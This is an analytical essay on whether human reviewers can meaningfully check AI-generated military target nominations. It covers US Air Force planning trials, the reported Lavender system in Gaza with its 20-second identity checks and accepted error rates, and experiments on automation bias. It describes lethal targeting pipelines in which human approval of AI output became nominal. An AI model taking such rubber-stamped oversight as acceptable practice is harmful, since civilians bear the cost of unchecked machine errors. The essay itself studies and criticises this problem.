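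This comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance, on problems that the organisers had designed to be unfamiliar. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the operators were working beyond their normal training and had one hour to solve problems involving several kinds of forces. The organisers also had to introduce bad weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include it. Even so, producing a plan in under a minute is a large gain, and some of it would probably remain under fairer conditions.

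In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for three steps of the process in a larger trial called MASH. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but with the tool completed five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one participant's estimate, and a week of practice may explain some of the improvement. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

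If the team used to send a commander one tasking per hour and now sends five or six, the commander has at most 10 to 12 minutes for each. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the results supported the potential to "substantially expand the volume of viable options" for commanders, so increasing output is part of the purpose.

The Air Force's accounts of these trials mainly cover the speed, number and quality of the plans. They do not include how long operators spent checking a recommendation or what share of bad recommendations they caught, which one would need to know to judge whether human review kept pace. A plan can also be viable even if the target has been misidentified. In DASH 2 the tools started from an identified target, so they could have scored perfectly even if that target was actually the water tanker.

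### Whether faster checking can offset the volume

Software can reduce the work of checking as well as add to it. A program that displayed the images next to the coordinates would have spared the reviewer of the water tanker the five-minute wait. It could also show nearby hospitals, flag a contradictory radio intercept or remove duplicate nominations. Elizabeth Frost, who led a later DASH trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines could free operators' mental resources, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no workload figures.

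How much this helps depends on which part of the check gets faster. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes, six to collect information and four to judge it. If software collected the information instantly, each case would take four minutes. Our ten reviewers, busy 70% of the time, could then handle about 2,500 nominations a day instead of 1,000, which is still well short of 5,000. To reach that, the software would also have to halve the time for judgment, or the army would have to double the staff.

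If staffing stays the same, the time needed for an adequate check must fall at least as fast as the number of cases rises. If a new tool cuts the check from ten minutes to two, the shorter check is adequate only if reviewers still catch as many wrong nominations as before, and only a test with nominations known to be wrong can establish that.

They may fail such a test if the checking tool relies on the same data or software as the nomination, because the time saved is then time that reviewers used to spend on their own checks.

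Software meant to help operators can also add to their work. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one version of the software warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to reschedule. Operators using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed attention. Under the heavier workload, their drones waited longer than with a simple timeline.

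Finally, the reviewers have to keep the time they save. A headquarters that sees them coping easily may lower the score a target needs for the software to nominate it, or move half of the reviewers to other duties. In the cell with four-minute reviews, halving the staff would cut capacity to about 1,260 nominations a day, not much more than before the software arrived.

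## What is known of the reviews of Lavender's targets in Gaza

The best-known account of a person approving targets in seconds comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the war. They said a program called Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target he checked. The Israeli military rejects the account, and other reporting supports some parts of it better than others.

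### What Lavender reportedly did

In earlier wars, the officers said, only senior commanders counted as "human targets" whom the army could bomb in their homes. Intelligence staff had to cross-check the evidence that a man held that rank, find his address and find out when he was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. Staff had handled a few dozen names by hand, and now had to find tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israel had never tracked.

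As the officers described it to Abraham, Lavender found them in four steps:

1. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The software learned which features these people had in common.
3. It looked for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
4. The army set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

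A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features that a system like Lavender could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Such features are weaker evidence in war than in peacetime. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that displaced civilians also move repeatedly and borrow relatives' phones.

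A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that 37,000 was the most people the software had marked at one time, and that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the army defined the term broadly, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. The 37,000 figure does not count reviews, strikes or deaths.

### What happened in the 20 seconds

According to B., officers at first checked whether the software had made a mistake, but later they checked only whether the person was a man, which they could tell from the voice alone. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably an error.

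Abraham writes in his summary that an officer would spend 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. In B.'s own words, he spent 20 seconds "at this stage", which was only the check of the target's identity, and he did dozens of these checks a day. Other steps came between that check and the bombing, and B. said that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", meaning the expected harm to civilians.

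The voice check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a militant. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are not militants, and 10 of those 100 are women. A perfect check removes the 10 women and approves the 90 men, so the share of errors falls only from 10% to about 9%. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would have passed these men as well as actual militants, so approval was nominal for men on the list.

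A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. The table uses these figures, B.'s 20 seconds and a hypothetical half-hour review to show how much total time reviews of different lengths would have taken for a list of 37,000 people.

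| Review time per person | Total working time | Time needed by 300 analysts working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | About 6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | About 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | About 77 days |

The last column is too optimistic because not all 300 soldiers vetted targets, those who did also had to vet buildings, and the list kept changing. If a quarter of the 300 had been free to review people, the half-hour reviews would have taken a month. That would have been slow for an army trying to act quickly, but possible.

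B.'s workload also suggests that the length of the list doesn't fully explain the 20-second checks. Even 90 of them take only half an hour, so he could have spent several minutes on each man unless other duties filled the rest of his working day. The reasons he gave were that the software was usually right, that skipping the review saved time, and that superiors kept demanding more targets.

### What the later checks covered

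Take an invented man, a baker, who uses a phone that once belonged to a militant. Lavender marks him, and a reviewer hears a male voice and passes him. By the officers' account, the rest of the process would run roughly as follows:

1. An officer enters the baker in a tracking program called Where's Daddy?, which sends an alert when he appears to have come home.
2. Software estimates how many civilians are in the house. It takes the number of people who lived there before the war and reduces it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who have supposedly left. If half have left, a house with ten residents counts as five.
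3. The army compares the estimate with a preset limit. One source told Abraham that the limit for a junior militant was 20 civilians in the first weeks, and another said 15. B. said that it started at 15, fell to five after a week and then rose again.
4. If the strike is permitted, an aircraft bombs the house, sometimes hours after the alert.

The tracking shows where the baker is, and the estimate covers the people around him. None of these steps checks again whether he is a militant, so if the voice check misses a mistake, the others probably will too.

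The civilian estimate could at least stop a strike. B. complained that when the limit was five civilians, officers often could not attack because the whole family was at home. But this check depended on an accurate estimate, and one source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

A soldier who spoke to the Post described a similar method for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated the number of people in a district from the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the system showed green, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. In a district of 10,000 residents, an estimate of 2,400 gives 24% and a green light. If the estimate missed half of the people present because they were children without phones or adults with flat batteries, the true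 figure would be 48%, and a commander who saw only the colour could not have known.

The delay before the bombing caused further errors. One source told Abraham about a man who was at home at 8 p.m. and had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home where the intended target was absent.

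### Where the 10% figure comes from

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without checking why the software had selected each person or examining the raw intelligence.

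How the staff defined an error matters more than the size of their sample. If they checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 7% to 13%. But Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. Abraham describes the check in one place as a test of affiliation and in another as showing that 10% were not in the military wing. If the staff tested only for affiliation, the share of people who were not fighters was higher than 10%.

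B. said that the army also lowered the threshold on days without enough high-scoring targets and attacked people with lower scores. Lowering a threshold normally adds more doubtful cases, so a sample taken at one threshold cannot give the error rate at another. If the 10% error rate had held for the whole list at its peak, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people, but that number is only an illustration. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* adds that the 10% comes from the sources' description of an internal assessment, not from an independent audit.

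Some of the officers defended this way of working. One said that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, and that the army had to accept the software's margin of error. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s concern is serious, because grief and anger can distort judgment, but a second person without that grief, or a few minutes with the intelligence behind the score, could also have protected against this. If the officers' account is right, the army effectively made its decision about identity once, for the whole list, when it accepted the result of the sample.

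### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026), a longer statement, sets out the approvals the IDF's rules require. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, and an entry in Lavender can never be the only basis for identifying a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification. An operational commander decides whether to strike, and each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

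Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, gives a similar account from two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan. They call the software's contribution very preliminary and say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room". Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, says these reviewers sometimes send a target back.

Elliott argues that the military is largely describing how the process is supposed to work, while the officers are describing how people used it in the first weeks of the war. This explains much of the disagreement, since officers may not have carried out the independent examination that the rules require. Elliott also notes that the military has not explicitly denied the 20-second review time. This isn't an admission, but neither of the military's statements gives its own figure for the review time,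 a rejection rate or an error rate.

The accounts still conflict on whether the military examines each target individually. The military told +972 that it does, but B. said of the people his unit bombed that "we didn't go through them one by one".

The military's denial that it uses software to predict who is a militant is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by one of its officers, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture, which is good evidence that the military had such a tool but doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the tool's results in October 2023.

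Calling Lavender a database does not distinguish it from a target list as clearly as the military suggests. UPI (2024) observed that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. The important question is how much work an analyst had to do before a name in the database became a target.

### What the Washington Post found

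The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously. Three of them described Lavender's scores much as +972's sources had. Two people said that before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm it. The army cut this to one at the start of the war.

A soldier said that poorly trained staff in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. This person thought halving the checks was acceptable in a war, but added that "they sometimes cut all the work".

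Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, read this investigation differently. Their paper tests how cadets at the US military academy at West Point respond to advice from software, and they call the Israeli controversies beyond its scope. But in a footnote that cites only the Post, they say that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

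The Post's text supports this only in part. The range of three minutes to five hours contradicts the idea that every review took seconds, since even the shortest took nine times as long as B.'s. But the range covers both Lavender and Habsora (the Gospel), which recommends buildings and other sites, so it does not show how long a review of a person on Lavender's list usually took. The Post also reported the same check that B. described, and cases with no check at all, which can hardly have taken longer than his 20 seconds.

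The footnote's alternative explanation is also consistent with decisions made in seconds. Commanders can accept a 10% error rate and, for that reason, let reviewers spend only 20 seconds on each person, which is roughly what +972's sources say happened. A fairer footnote would have said that reviews varied widely and that the reports of very short ones remain credible.

### How strong the evidence is for each claim

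| Claim | Who reports it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants | +972's sources, and three people who spoke to the Post | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Four of +972's six sources | Says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives |
| At times the only check was that the target was male | +972's sources, and one person who spoke to the Post | Says its rules require independent examination |
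| That check took about 20 seconds | One officer | Gives no review time |
| About 10% of the people marked were errors | +972's sources, describing an internal check | Gives no error rate |
| The army set fixed limits on civilian deaths for junior targets | Two of +972's sources, and soldiers who spoke to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence | Says it assesses each strike individually |

The claim that reviewers checked only whether a target was male has better support than the better-known claim that each check took 20 seconds. +972 and the Post could have shared a source, since both withheld names, but the Post's account includes details that +972's lacks. Even if B. misjudged the time and needed a minute, the check would still have passed every civilian man.

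The Guardian's parallel report, in what appears to be a copy on Ednews, includes testimony from six intelligence officers and the same quotation about the 20 seconds, so it does not add a second witness to that figure. It attributes the 20 seconds and the remark about the machine acting "coldly" to two different people, whereas Abraham attributes both to B. One outlet may have simplified the attribution or tried to protect a source. Fortune (2024) noted that none of the officers was named and that it could not verify their accounts.

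Later publications often repeat the same testimony, so the number of citations is a poor guide to the number of witnesses. They can also change the wording, as when an analysis by West Point's Lieber Institute cites +972 for "at least 37,000" recommendations, although +972 gave that number as the peak.

Elliott looked for a check that did not depend on anonymous sources. The military announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were available for targeting at any time, and thought it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently. His figures give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is short but far more than 20 seconds. The strikes also came before the army reportedly decided to adopt Lavender's lists, and the army may have known about some of the targets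 for years. The pace therefore shows great haste in the opening days but does not test B.'s claim.

In a comment on Elliott's article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that a lawyer need not review every target and that scholars should treat anonymous testimony with extreme caution. He is right that lawyers can skip some targets when commanders and staff know the law well, but that doesn't address the officers' complaint that nobody, lawyer or not, examined the intelligence.

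In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia concluded that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. He also noted that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza. That could explain why one officer spent 20 seconds on a target while another spent hours.

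The debate revived in 2026, partly because of the documentary *NAZA*. Neustein (2026) defended Lavender as inevitable in an op-ed, *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*. According to Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she argued that the hostages in Gaza and foreign pressure for a shorter war left Israel too little time to rely on human checks alone, and that doing so might have led to less precise attacks. The lack of time is a reasonable argument for letting software search the data, but a weaker one for confirming only a target's sex, because a reviewer could have used some of the time saved to look at the evidence. On the other side, Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Neither argument shows how long the reviews took.

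The military's records could show how much time reviewers spent and which files they opened, if its systems stored this, but they might not show how often the approvals were wrong. After earlier assassinations, Israeli intelligence had checked whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this check for junior militants marked by AI to save time, and often did not know whom it had killed.

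## Why reviewers defer to the machine

Officer B. kept his checks of Lavender's targets short partly because the software was usually right, so reviewers may defer to a machine even when they have time to check its output. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades, first in aviation and later in medicine.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that one should follow. Kahn and colleagues give USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Either mistake can kill civilians, depending on whether the machine's advice was to attack or to hold fire.

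### Errors of commission and omission

A person who relies on a machine can make an error of commission by acting on its wrong advice, or an error of omission by failing to act because it gave no warning. The reviewer who approves a strike on the water tanker because the software identifies it as a rocket launcher makes an error of commission. Suppose the software also checks each target against a map of hospitals, and the map lacks a clinic that opened last month. A reviewer who sees no warning and looks no further makes an error of omission.

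The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who studied automation bias in 1999, attributed it to reduced effort. In a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, they argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to think carefully about the evidence they have. On this view, the label "rocket launcher" may lead reviewers to skip the images altogether, rather than compare the two and find the label more convincing.

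*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested for both errors in people using software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed mistakes the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. But they made far fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were right, so relying on the alerts was not foolish.

Researchers used to associate automation bias mainly with people who monitor a machine while doing other things. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a literature review, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found it in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to check. Checking a target file is closer to diagnosis than to monitoring. Lyell and Coiera suspected the mental load of the decision was responsible, but the evidence is mixed, because neither complexity nor interruptions made a difference in the prescribing study.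 A quiet room and a simple screen may therefore not be enough to prevent the bias.

### Boredom and rare errors

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. The Patriot crews struggled to stay vigilant through hours of boredom before a minute of panic. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

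A reviewer of target files has one advantage over a Patriot crew, which is that a target image stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images do the same, unlike the brief signals used in vigilance experiments. A reviewer who misses something has therefore often stopped looking too soon.

People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated baggage for target items. When the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports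 that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives the usual explanation, which is that people inspect less of the image before they answer "nothing there".

Professional experience does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same mammograms in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers when these were as rare as in normal screening, and 12% when they were common. The cancers were the same in both settings, so the specialists can't have missed more because the cancers were harder to see.

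*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), however, found that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses, which people correct if they can go back. A simple way to apply this finding would be a button that lets reviewers withdraw an approval within a few minutes. It would help reviewers who notice at once that they clicked too quickly, but not those who never saw anything wrong.

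In a targeting cell, wrong nominations are the rare item. If one nomination in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 90 a day meets fewer than one wrong nomination per day on average. Without feedback, the reviewer won't learn which wrong nominations they approved. The task is also less clearly defined than looking for a knife in a bag, because a nomination can be wrong in many ways (the wrong man, an old address, a clinic next door). This probably makes errors harder to find than in the laboratory.

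### Why better software can leave harder errors

Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was "constantly highly accurate" than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. But the finding compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy, so it does not show that people defer more to a machine that is right 99% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time.

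The conclusion is still plausible. Greater accuracy makes errors rarer, which strengthens the low-prevalence effect and gives users more reason to trust the machine. The errors that remain may also be more convincing. Engineers will fix software that mistakes buses for rocket launchers sooner than software that mistakes water tankers for them, because a tanker under trees can fool people too.

Reviewers can defer strongly even when the machine is often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right,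 but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Better software can still mean fewer mistaken attacks in total. Suppose an old program gets 100 of 1,000 nominations wrong and reviewers catch 60 of them, so 40 get through. A new program gets only 10 wrong, but reviewers have become less alert and catch 3, so 7 get through. The army makes fewer mistakes, although each wrong nomination now has a 70% chance of approval instead of 40%. If the army then responds by processing 10,000 nominations, 70 wrong ones get through, compared with 40 under the old program.

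### The nine-country experiment

Most of this evidence comes from medicine and airport security, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) used a military task to test 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten real rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds, and the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either having undergone "extensive testing and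 training" or still undergoing both.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since random advice would often have agreed with their first answer, they must have changed it in more than 23% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them. The figure also includes people who corrected a mistake, so it measures how readily people follow advice, not how often they are wrong to follow it.

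Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as aversion among beginners, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgment among people who know a lot. The rise and fall are statistically significant but small, and few participants were near the top of the scale of AI background. The rate of changing answers also varied with skill at the task, from about 18% among people who got every practice round right to over 25% among those who got none right.

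Participants changed their answers most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, so they didn't defer only to machines. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear difference between human and machine advisers. In that study, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, and the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed the civilians. About 48% of each group changed their choice. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed it again after the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. But part of what people call automation bias may be a general readiness to follow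 advice.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Result in the analysed rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
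|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are shares of all analysed rounds, including those with correct advice. The last row counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores, so it better measures how often wrong advice misled people. There too, the cadets' rate is less than half the civilians'.

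The 45% probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But the 236 cadets had 1,180 easy rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which implies roughly 519 easy rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. The rates for wrong advice would also understate how often cadets gave way to the AI, because a cadet whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to abandon.

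It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after adjustment for this difference, which is some evidence that skill was not the whole explanation. West Point's training in AI and decision-making may have helped. But the cadets had volunteered, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the training was the cause.

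### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference. After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, participants took part in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried.

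A robot then gave its opinion, which was random and contradicted the participant half the time. The participant could change the identification and then decided whether to fire a missile. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. Their accuracy in these rounds fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

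People reversed 65.1% of their identifications even when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box, so the robot's human appearance was not the main reason they deferred. The robot had told people that it could be wrong, but they never learned whether it had been.

Uncertainty seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, people who deferred to the machine had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. Once the symbol had disappeared, participants had nothing to check. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A reviewer who receives a position and a label but no images is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

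### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments reproduces a targeting cell. The table compares the West Point study with a typical cell and gives the probable direction of each difference. The directions are judgments, because none of these studies varied all of these conditions.

| West Point experiment | Targeting cell | Probable effect on deference in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| People answered before they saw the advice | The reviewer usually starts from a nomination | More |
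| They had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft | The reviewer may have minutes or hours | Less, if the reviewer uses the time |
| There were ten rounds, in a survey of about 12 minutes | The queue may last all shift | More |
| Advice was right or wrong at random | Most nominations may be right | More |
| In easy rounds, the picture was enough to check the answer | The file may lack the original evidence | More |
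| Nobody could die | A mistaken approval can kill | Probably less |
| Rejecting advice had no consequences | A rejected launcher may fire on the reviewer's own side | More |

The order of events is probably the most important difference. A cadet who has just called an aircraft friendly has an opinion to defend, while a reviewer who opens a file marked "rocket launcher" may never form an opinion of their own. The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, but Holbrook's participants still followed random advice despite the thought of dead children. They were only playing, though, and real responsibility may have a stronger effect.

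Most of the differences suggest that reviewers would follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did, so an army should not use 3.9% or even 8.3% as an estimate for its own staff. Holbrook's figures would be just as poor an estimate, because a reviewer with good images and ten minutes can do far more than guess at a symbol.

### When deference is rational

Sometimes a reviewer should defer to the software. Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The reviewer sees the same images and judges 70% of cases correctly, regardless of whether the software was right. The reviewer will then doubt 285 of the right nominations (30% of 950) and 35 of the wrong ones (70% of 50). The software is therefore right in 285 of the 320 cases where they disagree, or 89%.

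If the reviewer rejected all 320, the final decision would be correct in only 700 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 950 if the reviewer approved everything. A reviewer who cares only about accuracy should therefore approve everything, but the army would get the same results without a reviewer. Approval under these conditions is nominal even if the reviewer is conscientious and reasons well.

However, accuracy is a poor standard if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the army considers a mistaken attack ten times as bad as a missed target. Rejecting the 320 doubtful nominations prevents 35 mistaken attacks, which are as bad as 350 missed targets, but misses only 285 real ones. The reviewer should therefore reject all 320, although the software is probably right about each of them. The same holds whenever the army considers a mistaken attack more than about eight times as bad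 as a missed target. B.'s colleagues were implicitly making this kind of choice when they accepted the software's margin of error for junior militants.

Independent information helps much more than a second opinion on the same images. Suppose that in 30 of the 50 wrong cases, a radio intercept that the software never received shows that the vehicle belongs to a farmer. A reviewer who reads the intercepts and otherwise defers to the software will reject those 30 nominations and no correct ones, so mistaken attacks fall from 50 to 20.

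Participants in Holbrook's second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If that had been true, people who were only about 50% sure would have been right to follow it. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, and the experiment gave them no way to find out that they were wrong.

### What has been tried against deference

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's advice is a limited remedy. Holbrook's participants did this in every round and still gave way in most disagreements. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of conscious deliberation first, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals.

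A reviewer's first answer may also become less independent over time. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A reviewer who has read thousands of the software's nominations could likewise reproduce its judgment before seeing it. To keep the two judgments independent, an army might need some reviewers who learned the job without the software.

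Forced delays have done poorly at helping people catch rare errors. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a search task, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found more of the rare items only when the task included short periods in which those items were common and people learned whether they had been right. This change also led to more false alarms. A targeting cell could create such periods by seeding errors (nominations known to be wrong), but reviewers would probably also reject more correct nominations.

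Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare items faster and more accurately when they received larger rewards for some items than for others, but how often an item appeared had a stronger effect than the reward.

Attempts to show people how uncertain the machine is have had mixed results. In the nine-country experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested instead of still in testing raised the share of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points. The cadets paid more attention to such descriptions and changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested. The young civilians in the comparison group made almost no distinction. These descriptions applied to the adviser in general, so they did not tell anyone which answers to doubt. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011)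 lists up-to-date confidence levels for the machine's output among the measures that can reduce the bias. Such levels would be more useful to a reviewer, provided they were low when the software was likely to be wrong.

Explanations can make reviewers defer more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Reviewers also can't rely on their own confidence to tell them when their trust is misplaced. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians used a conversational AI for difficult eye cases, and their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

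Training people to expect errors may work better than telling them that they are responsible. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job candidates with the help of an AI system. In the first task, those told that the system could make errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed information, compared with 48 seconds in the control group (a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations) and 55 seconds among those told that they were responsible for the decision. These numbers are only suggestive, because each group had around 30 people and times varied greatly between individuals. The warned group also spent less time on another part of the file (121 seconds against 234), so the warning may have changed where people looked more than how long they looked.

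The nine-country survey suggests that a brief introduction to AI could backfire. If a course moved people from the least knowledge of AI to a moderate amount, and they followed the survey's pattern, they would follow AI advice 25% of the time instead of 20%. The survey compared different people and did not train anyone, so the result is a reason to test a course before relying on it. West Point's courses last much longer, and practice on the task itself may be as important as lessons about AI.

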